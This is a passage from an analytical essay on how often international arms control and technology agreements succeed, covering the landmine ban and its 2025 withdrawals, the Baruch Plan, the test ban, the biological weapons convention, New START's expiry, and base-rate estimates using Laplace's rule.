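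Some countries outside the landmine treaty also changed their behaviour. Amnesty International USA reported in 2020 that the United States had used only one mine since 1991, and had not exported any since 1992 or made any since 1997. More than 50 countries once produced mines, and 41 of them had stopped, although most of those 41 are treaty members. ICBL-CMC still lists 12 producers outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. Erickson concludes that many of the powerful countries that refused to join "have generally complied" with the treaty.

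The treaty was not responsible for all the restraint on landmines, since the United States stopped exporting them five years before the treaty existed, perhaps in response to the same public pressure that later produced it. American restraint was also easy to reverse. In late 2024 President Joe Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled Biden's limits on American use in December 2025. In his memo (Department of War, 2025), Hegseth asked officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days.

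Countries that saw a pressing military need for mines showed much less restraint. Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since monitoring began in 1999. A ban that a weapon's main holders do not join can make the weapon less acceptable and less common, but there is only weak evidence that it restrains those countries in a serious war.

Campaigners later applied the same approach to nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning them, but no country that has nuclear weapons has joined. Nearly every member had already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never to acquire them, whereas most members of the mine ban had mines to destroy.

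### The European withdrawals

Five countries near Russia were the first members ever to leave the mine ban. They gave notice in 2025, after the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

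Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country at war remains bound until the fighting ends. It instead declared the treaty suspended, and the other members formally rejected the move at their meeting in December 2025. They expressed only "regret" there over the five withdrawals, which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said was too weak.

The withdrawals support Rutherford's observation that most members had given up little they needed. Once the Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided they needed mines, they left. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, bringing the total to 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The cluster munitions convention has lost one member, Lithuania, which left in March 2025.

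### How the four bans score

| Test | Chemical weapons | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | 1992 | 1995 | 1997 | 2008 |
| In force | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2010 |
| Main holders joined | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Largely obeyed by members | Yes, with serious exceptions such as Syria | No confirmed use, but no inspections | Mostly, though Ukraine appears to have used mines | Mostly |
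| Still standing in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after five withdrawals | Yes, after one withdrawal |

Some members of the mine ban have also missed their deadlines for destroying stockpiled mines. Greece should have destroyed its stocks by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but ICBL-CMC reported in 2025 that both still had some.

The chemical and laser bans show that the United States, Russia and China will sometimes give up a weapon. By the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a chemical treaty, and the military value of chemical weapons was in doubt. The laser ban let armies keep the lasers they already relied on. Neither condition held for landmines in 1997, at least for the United States, which wanted them for Korea. None of the three countries has joined a total ban on landmines, so a 1997 prediction that they would all refuse is still correct after 29 years.

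## When were the sceptics right?

People who doubted the landmine ban were right that the great powers would stay out, but wrong that the treaty would fail as a result. Other agreements have failed more completely. Some talks produced no text, and one treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years. Members broke two other bans on a large scale, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired. Pessimists predicted several of these failures. Their reasons also need checking, because a prediction that was right by luck is little help in judging the next case.

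### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer was based on a report prepared that spring under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts, describes the plan. A new United Nations authority would own and operate every mine, refinery and plant that produced material for bombs. It would also supply fuel to countries' power stations and inspect them. Nobody in the 1940s proposed anything as far-reaching for any other weapon.

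President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. Baruch added penalties for countries that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, and then discuss controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949.

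Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and helped write the original report, foresaw this in unusual detail. According to Lilienthal's published diary, he predicted in July 1946 that the commission would split ten to two, that Moscow would use its veto, and that Americans would take the refusal as proof of warlike intentions.

The plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had offered gentler terms. In August 1945, ten months before he spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the plan had included foreign ownership of Soviet mines from the start. Supporters of the original report often blamed Baruch's terms for the failure, and those terms certainly made it easier for Moscow to refuse.

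A government did propose such a plan, so a sceptic who expected no government to do so would have been wrong. According to the historians excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals, fear of atomic war, the recent experience of a terrible war and lobbying by scientists made a radical plan respectable, even among people who doubted it, but the support could be "tenuous and fleeting". One idea from the plan, inspecting civilian plants for early signs of diversion, later became part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's system.

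### The disarmament conference of 1932–34

The peace treaty of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, banned a German air force, and described these limits as a first step towards disarmament by everyone. The other powers did not hold a general disarmament conference until February 1932, in Geneva.

In a speech in October 1928, Winston Churchill mocked disarmament talks with a fable about zoo animals holding a disarmament conference. The rhinoceros wants to ban teeth as barbarous but keep horns, which it says are mainly for defence. The fable was a joke rather than a forecast, but it described one of the main difficulties of the 1932 World Disarmament Conference well. Delegates spent months trying to agree on which weapons were offensive, and governments tended to consider their own defensive.

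That argument slowed the talks but did not end them. The historian David Kaiser writes in Time that the British and French governments had finally accepted that they must disarm somewhat and perhaps allow Germany slightly larger forces. Then Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. France refused to let him triple the size of the German army, and that October he withdrew Germany from the conference and the League of Nations. The conference petered out in 1934 without a treaty, and in 1935 Hitler reintroduced conscription and announced a new air force.

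Churchill identified a real obstacle, but the decisive one was a change of government that nobody could have counted on in 1928. Gorbachev's rise to power had the opposite effect, contributing a great deal to the 1987 missile treaty. A long-range forecast about a treaty is partly a forecast about who will be in power, so an unexpected change of leadership can prove either pessimists or optimists wrong.

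Although the Geneva talks failed, great powers did sometimes limit their weapons between the wars. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, and they extended the limits to smaller ships in 1930. The system lasted until 1936, when Japan, by then under the sway of its armed forces, refused to be bound any longer.

### Plastics and shipping

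Two ongoing negotiations have also failed so far to produce an agreement. One is over a treaty against plastic pollution, which governments started working on in 2022. Meetings in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 both ended without agreement (Jendrischik 2026, *Plastikabkommen*).

The main dispute is over whether to limit plastic production. About 100 countries want the treaty to deal with the growth in production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The chairman of the talks, Julio Cordano, has written a guide for delegates with optional wording that would leave production out. He says everybody must be able to accept the result, which gives opponents something close to a veto. Juan Carlos Monterrey, a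 former negotiator for Panama, said on 4 December 2026 that the guide "takes us further from a treaty". Negotiators meet again in Nairobi in March 2027.

Shipping produces about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gases. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates ships, approved draft rules that would set emissions limits for ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. The charge would be the first global price on any industry's emissions. The rules still needed formal adoption, but the United States threatened countries that supported them with sanctions and visa restrictions, and in October 2025 governments passed a Saudi motion to delay the decision by a year, as ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports.

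On 4 December 2026, governments at the UN shipping talks again put off a decision on the draft climate regulations. Most governments support the draft, including those of the European Union, China and Brazil, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But the governments at the talks agreed to continue from a weaker outline. Ships would face one set of targets instead of two, at least at first, and companies that missed them could invest in green shipping projects instead of paying into a fund. The next talks are in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

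Schuler (2026), in *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*, correctly forecast this outcome on 1 December. But the talks had already started and the split was obvious, so a forecast made three days ahead is weak evidence that anyone can judge a treaty years in advance. Tonga's warning is a better test. Its delegation feared that the remaining differences would "prove insurmountable" at the next meeting.

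Unlike the campaigners for the landmine ban, the majority at the IMO chose not to force the issue. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports the argument of the agency's head, Arsenio Dominguez, that deciding at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules and checks that would have to follow. Holding back may be wise, but it lets a minority delay a measure that most members want. Predictions that governments would never adopt either agreement have not yet been proved wrong, but they can have stood for at most four years on plastics and twenty months on the shipping draft, a short time for a treaty.

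### The test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 partial ban had left out. Countries negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where a single country could block a text, and India did so in August 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes how supporters then took the unusual step of bringing the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which could decide by majority vote. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

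But the drafters had created a second obstacle by requiring 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 179 ratifications by other countries in September 2026, but the treaty cannot enter into force without these nine.

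India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said in 1996 that her country would never sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Thirty years later India still has not signed, though she was announcing a policy more than making a forecast. Her statement mattered a great deal because India is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. Anyone who believed her could have concluded that the treaty was unlikely to take effect soon.

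Opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the US Senate argued that it would make American weapons harder to modernise and that other countries would cheat without being caught. In October 1999 the treaty won 48 of the 67 votes it needed. The argument about cheating is still unsettled. American officials now accuse China and Russia of very small secret tests, which both deny. Inspectors could visit a suspected site to check if the treaty were in force, but it isn't, partly because the Senate rejected it.

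Testing nevertheless almost stopped. Countries had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996. Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out confirmed tests, and none has done so since September 2017. When President Bill Clinton signed the treaty, he told the UN that the nuclear powers' signatures would create a norm against testing even before it entered into force.

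The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was not the only reason nuclear testing declined. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. But France and China held their last acknowledged tests in 1996, the year they signed the treaty, and a worldwide network of sensors set up for it would make a sizeable test very hard to hide. Someone who predicted that the ban would never become binding law has been right so far, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that testing would continue as before.

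The restraint looks less secure than it did. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests because other countries were testing. His energy secretary quickly denied that any explosions were planned, and there have been none. But *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigned for the treaty, warns that the White House is probably still considering its options.

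### Two bans that members broke

At the 1899 Hague peace conference, governments promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. They gave up little by doing so. Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo* notes that delegates did not seem to find the subject very important, because nobody had developed the weapon yet.

The American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, voted against the ban. He argued that such shells did not yet exist in usable form, so governments would be deciding in ignorance of the facts. He also saw no reason to think gas crueller than sinking a ship at night with everyone on board. His first argument turned out to be a good one. When the German army began large gas attacks in April 1915, it released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, a method the declaration's wording did not cover. Before long both sides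 were clearly breaking the declaration by firing gas shells, something Mahan had not predicted.

Governments can sometimes usefully ban a weapon before it exists. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was close to such a ban, and it has held, although no war between great powers has tested it. The second ban on gas, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, also held better than the first. The European powers did not use gas against one another's armies in the Second World War.

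In a passage from *Army of None* reproduced by AI Safety Fundamentals, Paul Scharre attributes the restraint in using poison gas in World War II mainly to fear of retaliation. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to use in return. He adds that "no gas" is a rule enemies can easily follow without talking to each other, whereas attempts to spare civilians from bombing had no equally clear rule and broke down.

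The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is unusual because Britain, which proposed a ban in 1968, said at the time that verification was not technically possible. Germs grow quickly in ordinary laboratory equipment, but Britain thought a ban was worth having anyway. By 1969 the United States had decided that the weapons were of little military use and had renounced its own. The convention therefore has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

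The British judgement of 1968 was correct, and the consequences were about as bad as a sceptic could have feared. The Soviet Union helped to bring the convention into force in 1975 while secretly expanding its own programme, which became the largest in history and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials were suspicious but could not prove what had happened, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

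Members then tried to add inspections. After more than six years of negotiations, they had a nearly complete draft protocol, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The talks collapsed because they required consensus.

Mahley's first reason is difficult to check because nobody has tried the inspections he objected to. Iraq provides some evidence against it. UN inspectors, who had sweeping powers there after the war of 1991, noticed that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq had lost a war and could not send the inspectors home. Few governments would voluntarily give inspectors such powers, so Mahley may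 have been right about the weaker inspections that were proposed.

Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention today, and no government openly defends having such weapons. But no one knows how many have them in secret, as Britain's warning implied.

### New START runs out

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. In early 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years, the longest extension it allowed.

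In 2019 the Russian arms control scholar Alexey Arbatov wrote that Cold War arms control "is collapsing" and that an uncontrolled arms race threatened to return. Eric Edelman, a former senior Pentagon official, quoted him in a September 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. Edelman thought the causes were the nuclear tests by new powers since 1998, worsening relations with Moscow, Russian violations of other treaties, and China's growing arsenal.

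The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and Edelman's list explains the outcome fairly well. Russia stopped inspections in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine, and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. It later offered to keep to the main limits for a while after the treaty expired. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August 2026 that Washington was not interested and wanted a "better" agreement that included China. Poor relations and China's arsenal clearly mattered, while the tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea seem to have mattered much less.

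Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, had made a different criticism in June 2021, saying that Biden had thrown away his leverage over future talks by extending the treaty without conditions. As his argument implied, no talks on a successor made progress. But a shorter extension might have just ended the limits sooner, and it is hard to believe that American leverage would have made much difference after the invasion of Ukraine.

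There is still no real negotiation between the United States and Russia. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported informal promise by both sides to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

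New START ran for its full term of fifteen years, unlike the INF Treaty, which collapsed. Both countries appear to have stayed within or close to New START's main limits for nearly all of that time. A sceptic who predicted that it would not be replaced was right, at least up to the end of 2026, but could not fairly call the treaty useless.

The Baruch Plan, the 1932 conference and the plastics and shipping talks all fail the first test, since states adopted no text. The other four agreements have mixed results:

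| Test | Test ban | Gas shells | Biological weapons | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text adopted | 1996 | 1899 | 1972 | 2010 |
| In force | No | 1900 | 1975 | 2011 |
| Main holders joined | Signed, but the US, Russia and China are not among the ratifiers | Yes in Europe, but not the US | Yes | Yes, though China was never part of it |
| Largely obeyed | Yes in practice, with disputed accusations | No | Not by the Soviet Union | Yes, until Russia stopped inspections in 2022 |
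| Still standing in December 2026 | Signed but not binding | Later bans on gas have overtaken it | Yes | No |

### Forecasts that were too hopeful

Optimists have also been confidently wrong. Governments gave themselves two years to finish the plastics talks that began in 2022, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026), but the talks have now taken four. In Prague in April 2009, President Obama promised that his administration would "immediately and aggressively" seek American ratification of the test ban. He left office nearly eight years later without having asked the Senate for a vote. Under the IMO's April 2025 timetable, shipping rules were supposed to be in force by 2027.

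| Prediction | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 10–2 split, then a Soviet veto (Oppenheimer, July 1946) | Dated | Right |
| A biological weapons ban cannot be verified (Britain, 1968) | Dated | Right so far |
| India will never sign the test ban (Ghose, 1996) | Dated, but also a policy | Unrefuted after 30 years |
| Signatures alone will create a norm against testing (Clinton, 1996) | Dated | Largely right |
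| The US will pursue ratification of the test ban at once (Obama, 2009) | Dated, but also a promise | Wrong |
| Cold War arms control is collapsing (Arbatov, 2019) | Dated | Right about New START |
| A plastics treaty within two years (governments, 2022) | Dated, but also a target | Wrong |
| Shipping rules in force by 2027 (IMO, 2025) | Dated, but also a target | Wrong |

None of the failed examples is purely a forecast, because officials set deadlines partly to put pressure on one another, and a president announcing a goal can't easily say he expects to miss it. The Federation of American Scientists' 1987 forecast of a chemical weapons treaty is a fairer test of optimism, and that treaty did come about, though later than predicted.

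Even so, the hopeful timetables all overlooked the ability of a minority to stop or delay a measure. A large majority of countries wanted the shipping rules, about 100 wanted to address plastic production, and Obama's party held most of the seats in the Senate. Changes of government made the shipping rules harder to pass, as the United States became their leading opponent. Dominguez admitted on 4 December that when the process began he had not anticipated how drastically the international landscape would change.

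In October 2026 Cordano still said that a plastics treaty was possible at the meeting in Nairobi in March 2027.

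## How often do attempts to control a technology by agreement succeed?

The cases so far cannot show how often agreements succeed, because most of them are famous for having worked or failed in a memorable way. Calculating a success rate requires counting all the attempts, and people define "attempt" differently.

The success rate of arms control depends on whether it is measured from proposals, talks or treaties. Suppose that campaigners and diplomats propose 100 limits on weapons, and governments open talks on 20 of them and adopt ten treaties, six of which restrain their members. An optimist can truthfully say that 60 percent of treaties work, and a pessimist that 94 percent of proposals fail. The relevant figure for predicting how current talks will end is 30 percent, because six of the 20 talks led to a treaty that worked. Real arguments about arms control often go wrong by confusing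 these rates.

Most published counts start from treaties, which have a text, a date and a list of members. Failed talks leave fewer records, and an idea that no government took up may leave none. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists the agreements proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. This is closer to what a forecaster needs because it includes proposals that were never signed, although somebody still has to decide what counts as a proposal.

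The success rate also depends on how long the count gives each proposal to succeed. In *Evolution of Treaties*, based partly on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, Bennett (2025) found that most arms control treaties take years or decades to make and depend on a political opening. A count that allowed five years would record many eventual treaties as failures. Bennett's study does not provide a success rate, because it concentrates on ten treaties chosen partly for their many ratifications and good compliance.

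### A catalogue of 44 attempts

The fullest catalogue of results is a table at the end of Scharre and Lamberth's paper, which comes from Scharre's doctoral thesis. Its 44 rows run from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Each row lists the weapon, the rule and the motive, with a short verdict on whether the rule restrained anyone. The verdicts are written rather than scored, but they fall roughly into six groups.

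| Verdict | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Blinding lasers, weapons in Antarctica |
| Generally or largely successful | 8 | Chemical weapons, nuclear non-proliferation |
| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Short-lived or collapsed | 6 | Navies between the wars, the INF Treaty |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, gas shells |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient Indian rules |

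Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 24 (59 percent) were successful or mostly successful. Counting only the 16 plain successes gives 39 percent, and adding the mixed results to the 24 gives 71 percent.

The rows vary in how much they cover. One row covers six treaties that restrict nuclear tests, while the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 takes up two rows. Some rows are not agreements between states, such as the Japanese shoguns' restrictions on making firearms, which lasted about 250 years. In three of the successes, rivals held back without any explicit agreement.

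Several of the successes were also easy. Four of the 16 keep weapons out of Antarctica, space, the moon and the seabed, and Scharre and Lamberth accept that such bans worked only in places where weapons had little military value. A high success rate may arise partly because governments tend to attempt agreements they expect to achieve.

The table's biggest omission is failed negotiations, such as the Baruch Plan and the disarmament conference of 1932. Only one row, on early proposals to ban submarines, consists entirely of bans that never took effect. Adding every failed negotiation would lower the 59 percent figure, but nobody has counted them, so the size of the drop is unknown.

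### What makes a limit hold?

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the results to how much states wanted a limit and how easily they could make it work. They think the weapon's military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but states have kept them because no other weapon offers the same decisive advantage.

States weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it seems. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one. The bayonet was only slightly useful, so Germany lost little by giving it up.

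For a limit to be workable, states need a clear line between what they may and may not do, and they must be able to respect it in the middle of a war. They also need some way to see whether others are complying, though satellites or spies may be enough. The chances are better when fewer states have to agree. The treaties between Washington and Moscow had complicated rules, but only two governments had to accept them, and the rules applied in peacetime.

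The table supports the point about clear lines. The rules on submarines, incendiary weapons and, under a 1980 agreement, landmines let countries keep the weapons but limited how they could use them. Two of these three sets of rules failed, and the third had mixed success. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have mattered much less. Countries have broken binding treaties in wartime, yet they have mostly kept to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that restricts exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons.

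This explanation is plausible, but Scharre and Lamberth illustrate it with the same cases it is meant to explain. It is easy to decide that a weapon had little military value once armies have given it up. A proper test would rate the military value of weapons before anyone knew the result, then compare the ratings with what happened.

### What a list of treaties can show

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have built a larger database of arms control agreements, which goes back to 1817. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days analysing it, so their results are quick first looks. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements by how the parties check on one another:

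- An independent body can verify what members do.
- Members report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports.
- Members can raise concerns with one another, but nothing obliges anyone to respond.
- There is no oversight of any kind.

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that inspections require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that the opportunity ended when relations with Russia worsened.

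The figures describe how governments designed agreements, not how well the agreements worked. The bans on blinding lasers and biological weapons both lack inspectors, but the first has held so far and the Soviet Union broke the second. Even in a decade without new agreements, inspectors of nuclear plants and chemical weapons kept working under older treaties. Still, a forecaster in 2000 who expected the pace of the previous ten years to continue would have been badly wrong.

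Timing can matter a great deal in arms control. Lippert's thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), divides the century after 1919 into periods when governments were broadly optimistic about peace and periods when they were not. Governments reached 29 of the 37 agreements in the optimistic periods, which made up only about a third of the time. That is eight or nine agreements a decade, compared with about one a decade in the other periods. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because many of the agreements were peace terms that the winners of the world wars imposed on the losers.

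Countries do not always ratify the treaties they sign. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Uppsala data, found that 28 percent of signatories had not ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The share was 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales. Newer United Nations records give somewhat lower shares for the nuclear ban and the Arms Trade Treaty. A treaty can succeed despite a gap of this size, since Scharre and Lamberth list the Outer Space Treaty as a success in their table.

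Andersson Sundén and colleagues also tested whether the gap depended on a treaty's design. They found no significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification measures, procedures for settling disputes, or whether a treaty had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with stricter checks had slightly smaller gaps. This is some evidence against the common view that tough inspections scare countries away, but governments that dislike inspections may refuse to sign, which would keep them out of the figures.

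A list of agreements cannot provide a success rate, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Every entry in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database is an agreement that states reached, so by the simplest test, whether they agreed on a text, the success rate would be 100 percent. The Centre's *AMC Data* project, which runs the database, says it is also developing data on negotiations and on how states carry out agreements, which could eventually supply the missing attempts.

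### Why arms control is rare

Arms control is very rare compared with the number of weapons governments could have limited. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as a puzzle. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and two rivals that agreed to build fewer weapons could save money while keeping the same balance of power.

The usual explanation for why countries fail to agree on controlling a technology is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. But the inspectors would also see things their government could use in a war, such as how well a base is defended.

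They set this out as a mathematical model in which one country might arm and a rival wants to stop it. The lowest level of monitoring that would deter the first country from cheating is *m*, which rises if the country could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. The highest level that is still safe for that country is *M*. Above *M*, the rival would learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and attack or build up its own forces.

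If the rival can reach *m* with its own spies and satellites, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspections, and a deal is possible only if *m* is no greater than *M*. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, they could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily see under construction, but did not limit armies or aircraft. Checking those would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal the weakness of its forces, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

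The most surprising case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, convincing American officials that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the inspectors wanted to see his palaces and the office that ran his personal security.

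The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but their share of spending does not measure how often talks fail, and three settings are not enough to determine how many other talks failed for the same reason.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues do in explaining ratification. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful mainly because neither side will accept enough inspection to satisfy them. This argument fits some disputes better than others. Opponents of the comprehensive test ban in the US Senate also wanted to modernise American weapons, and no amount of inspection would have removed that objection.

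If Coe and Vaynman are right, the success rate should rise with better satellites, more open societies, or a neutral inspector that both sides trust. A rate based on the years before satellites would then be too low for weapons that satellites can see, and would be of little use for estimating the rate for other weapons.

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Governments can adopt, join and obey a treaty while changing little, if they were already doing what it required. The largest review of whether treaties make a difference is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. They then combined the results of the 82 better studies.

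Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. Treaties on other subjects mostly did not, unless they included ways to enforce the rules. This is much less encouraging than the 59 percent from Scharre and Lamberth's table, but the two results are based on different measures of success. The table counts a ban on nuclear weapons as a success in a region where hardly any government wanted them, because nobody there has built one. A study that compared the region with what would have happened without the ban might find that the ban had no effect.

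The review's title is broader than its evidence. There are more than 250,000 treaties, and the 224 studies can have covered only a small fraction of them, presumably those whose effects are easiest to measure. Some treaties may also have had effects that the studies failed to detect.

The results can also depend on the method. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that estimates of what human rights treaties achieve have varied with the treaty and the type of analysis. An earlier study of the same convention found a weak benefit for one vaccine and none for another. Some governments also ratify treaties they do not intend to keep, to avoid criticism or to join an international organisation, and this can hide any effect on governments that do intend to comply.

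Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* recommends enforcement to make other kinds of treaty more effective. The Montreal Protocol, which threatened countries that didn't join with trade restrictions, is an encouraging example. But governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. If so, the penalties deserve less credit for compliance. Demanding penalties can also make agreement harder, as Baruch's demand did in 1946.

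### How little five cases can tell

Scharre and Lamberth's table can still give a rough base rate if the forecaster is clear about what it measures. Suppose an official wants to know whether a new treaty limiting the great powers' weapons would last. The broad reference class is all 41 attempts with a known result, of which 24 succeeded. But crossbows and bayonets have little to do with her question, so she might prefer the five rows in which great powers limited their main forces: navies between the wars, missile defences, medium-range missiles, long-range nuclear weapons, and tanks and aircraft in Europe. The table lists only the limits on long-range nuclear weapons as successful with no note that they were short-lived or collapsed, which gives a success rate of one in five, or 20 percent.

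Raw percentages are unreliable when there are so few cases. A coin that lands on heads the first time has come up heads 100 percent of the time, but nobody would bet on that. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a simple correction:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure. With no real cases it gives 50 percent, and with hundreds of them the two imaginary ones barely change the estimate. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every possible success rate was equally likely. For the official's five cases, one of which was a success, it gives (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 29 percent.

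| Reference class | Successes | Raw rate | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts with a known result | 24 of 41 | 59% | 58% |
| Great-power limits, as listed in 2022 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 29% |
| The same, if New START's expiry counts as a failure | 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% |
| The same, if restraint for some years is enough | 5 of 5 | 100% | 86% |
| Great-power limits as listed, plus the Baruch Plan and the 1932 conference | 1 of 7 | 14% | 22% |

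New START's expiry in February 2026 halves the estimate for the narrow class but would lower the broad estimate only from 58 to 56 percent. The definition of success matters even more, since the same five cases give an estimate of 14 percent if a limit must still be in place and 86 percent if it only had to work for a while.

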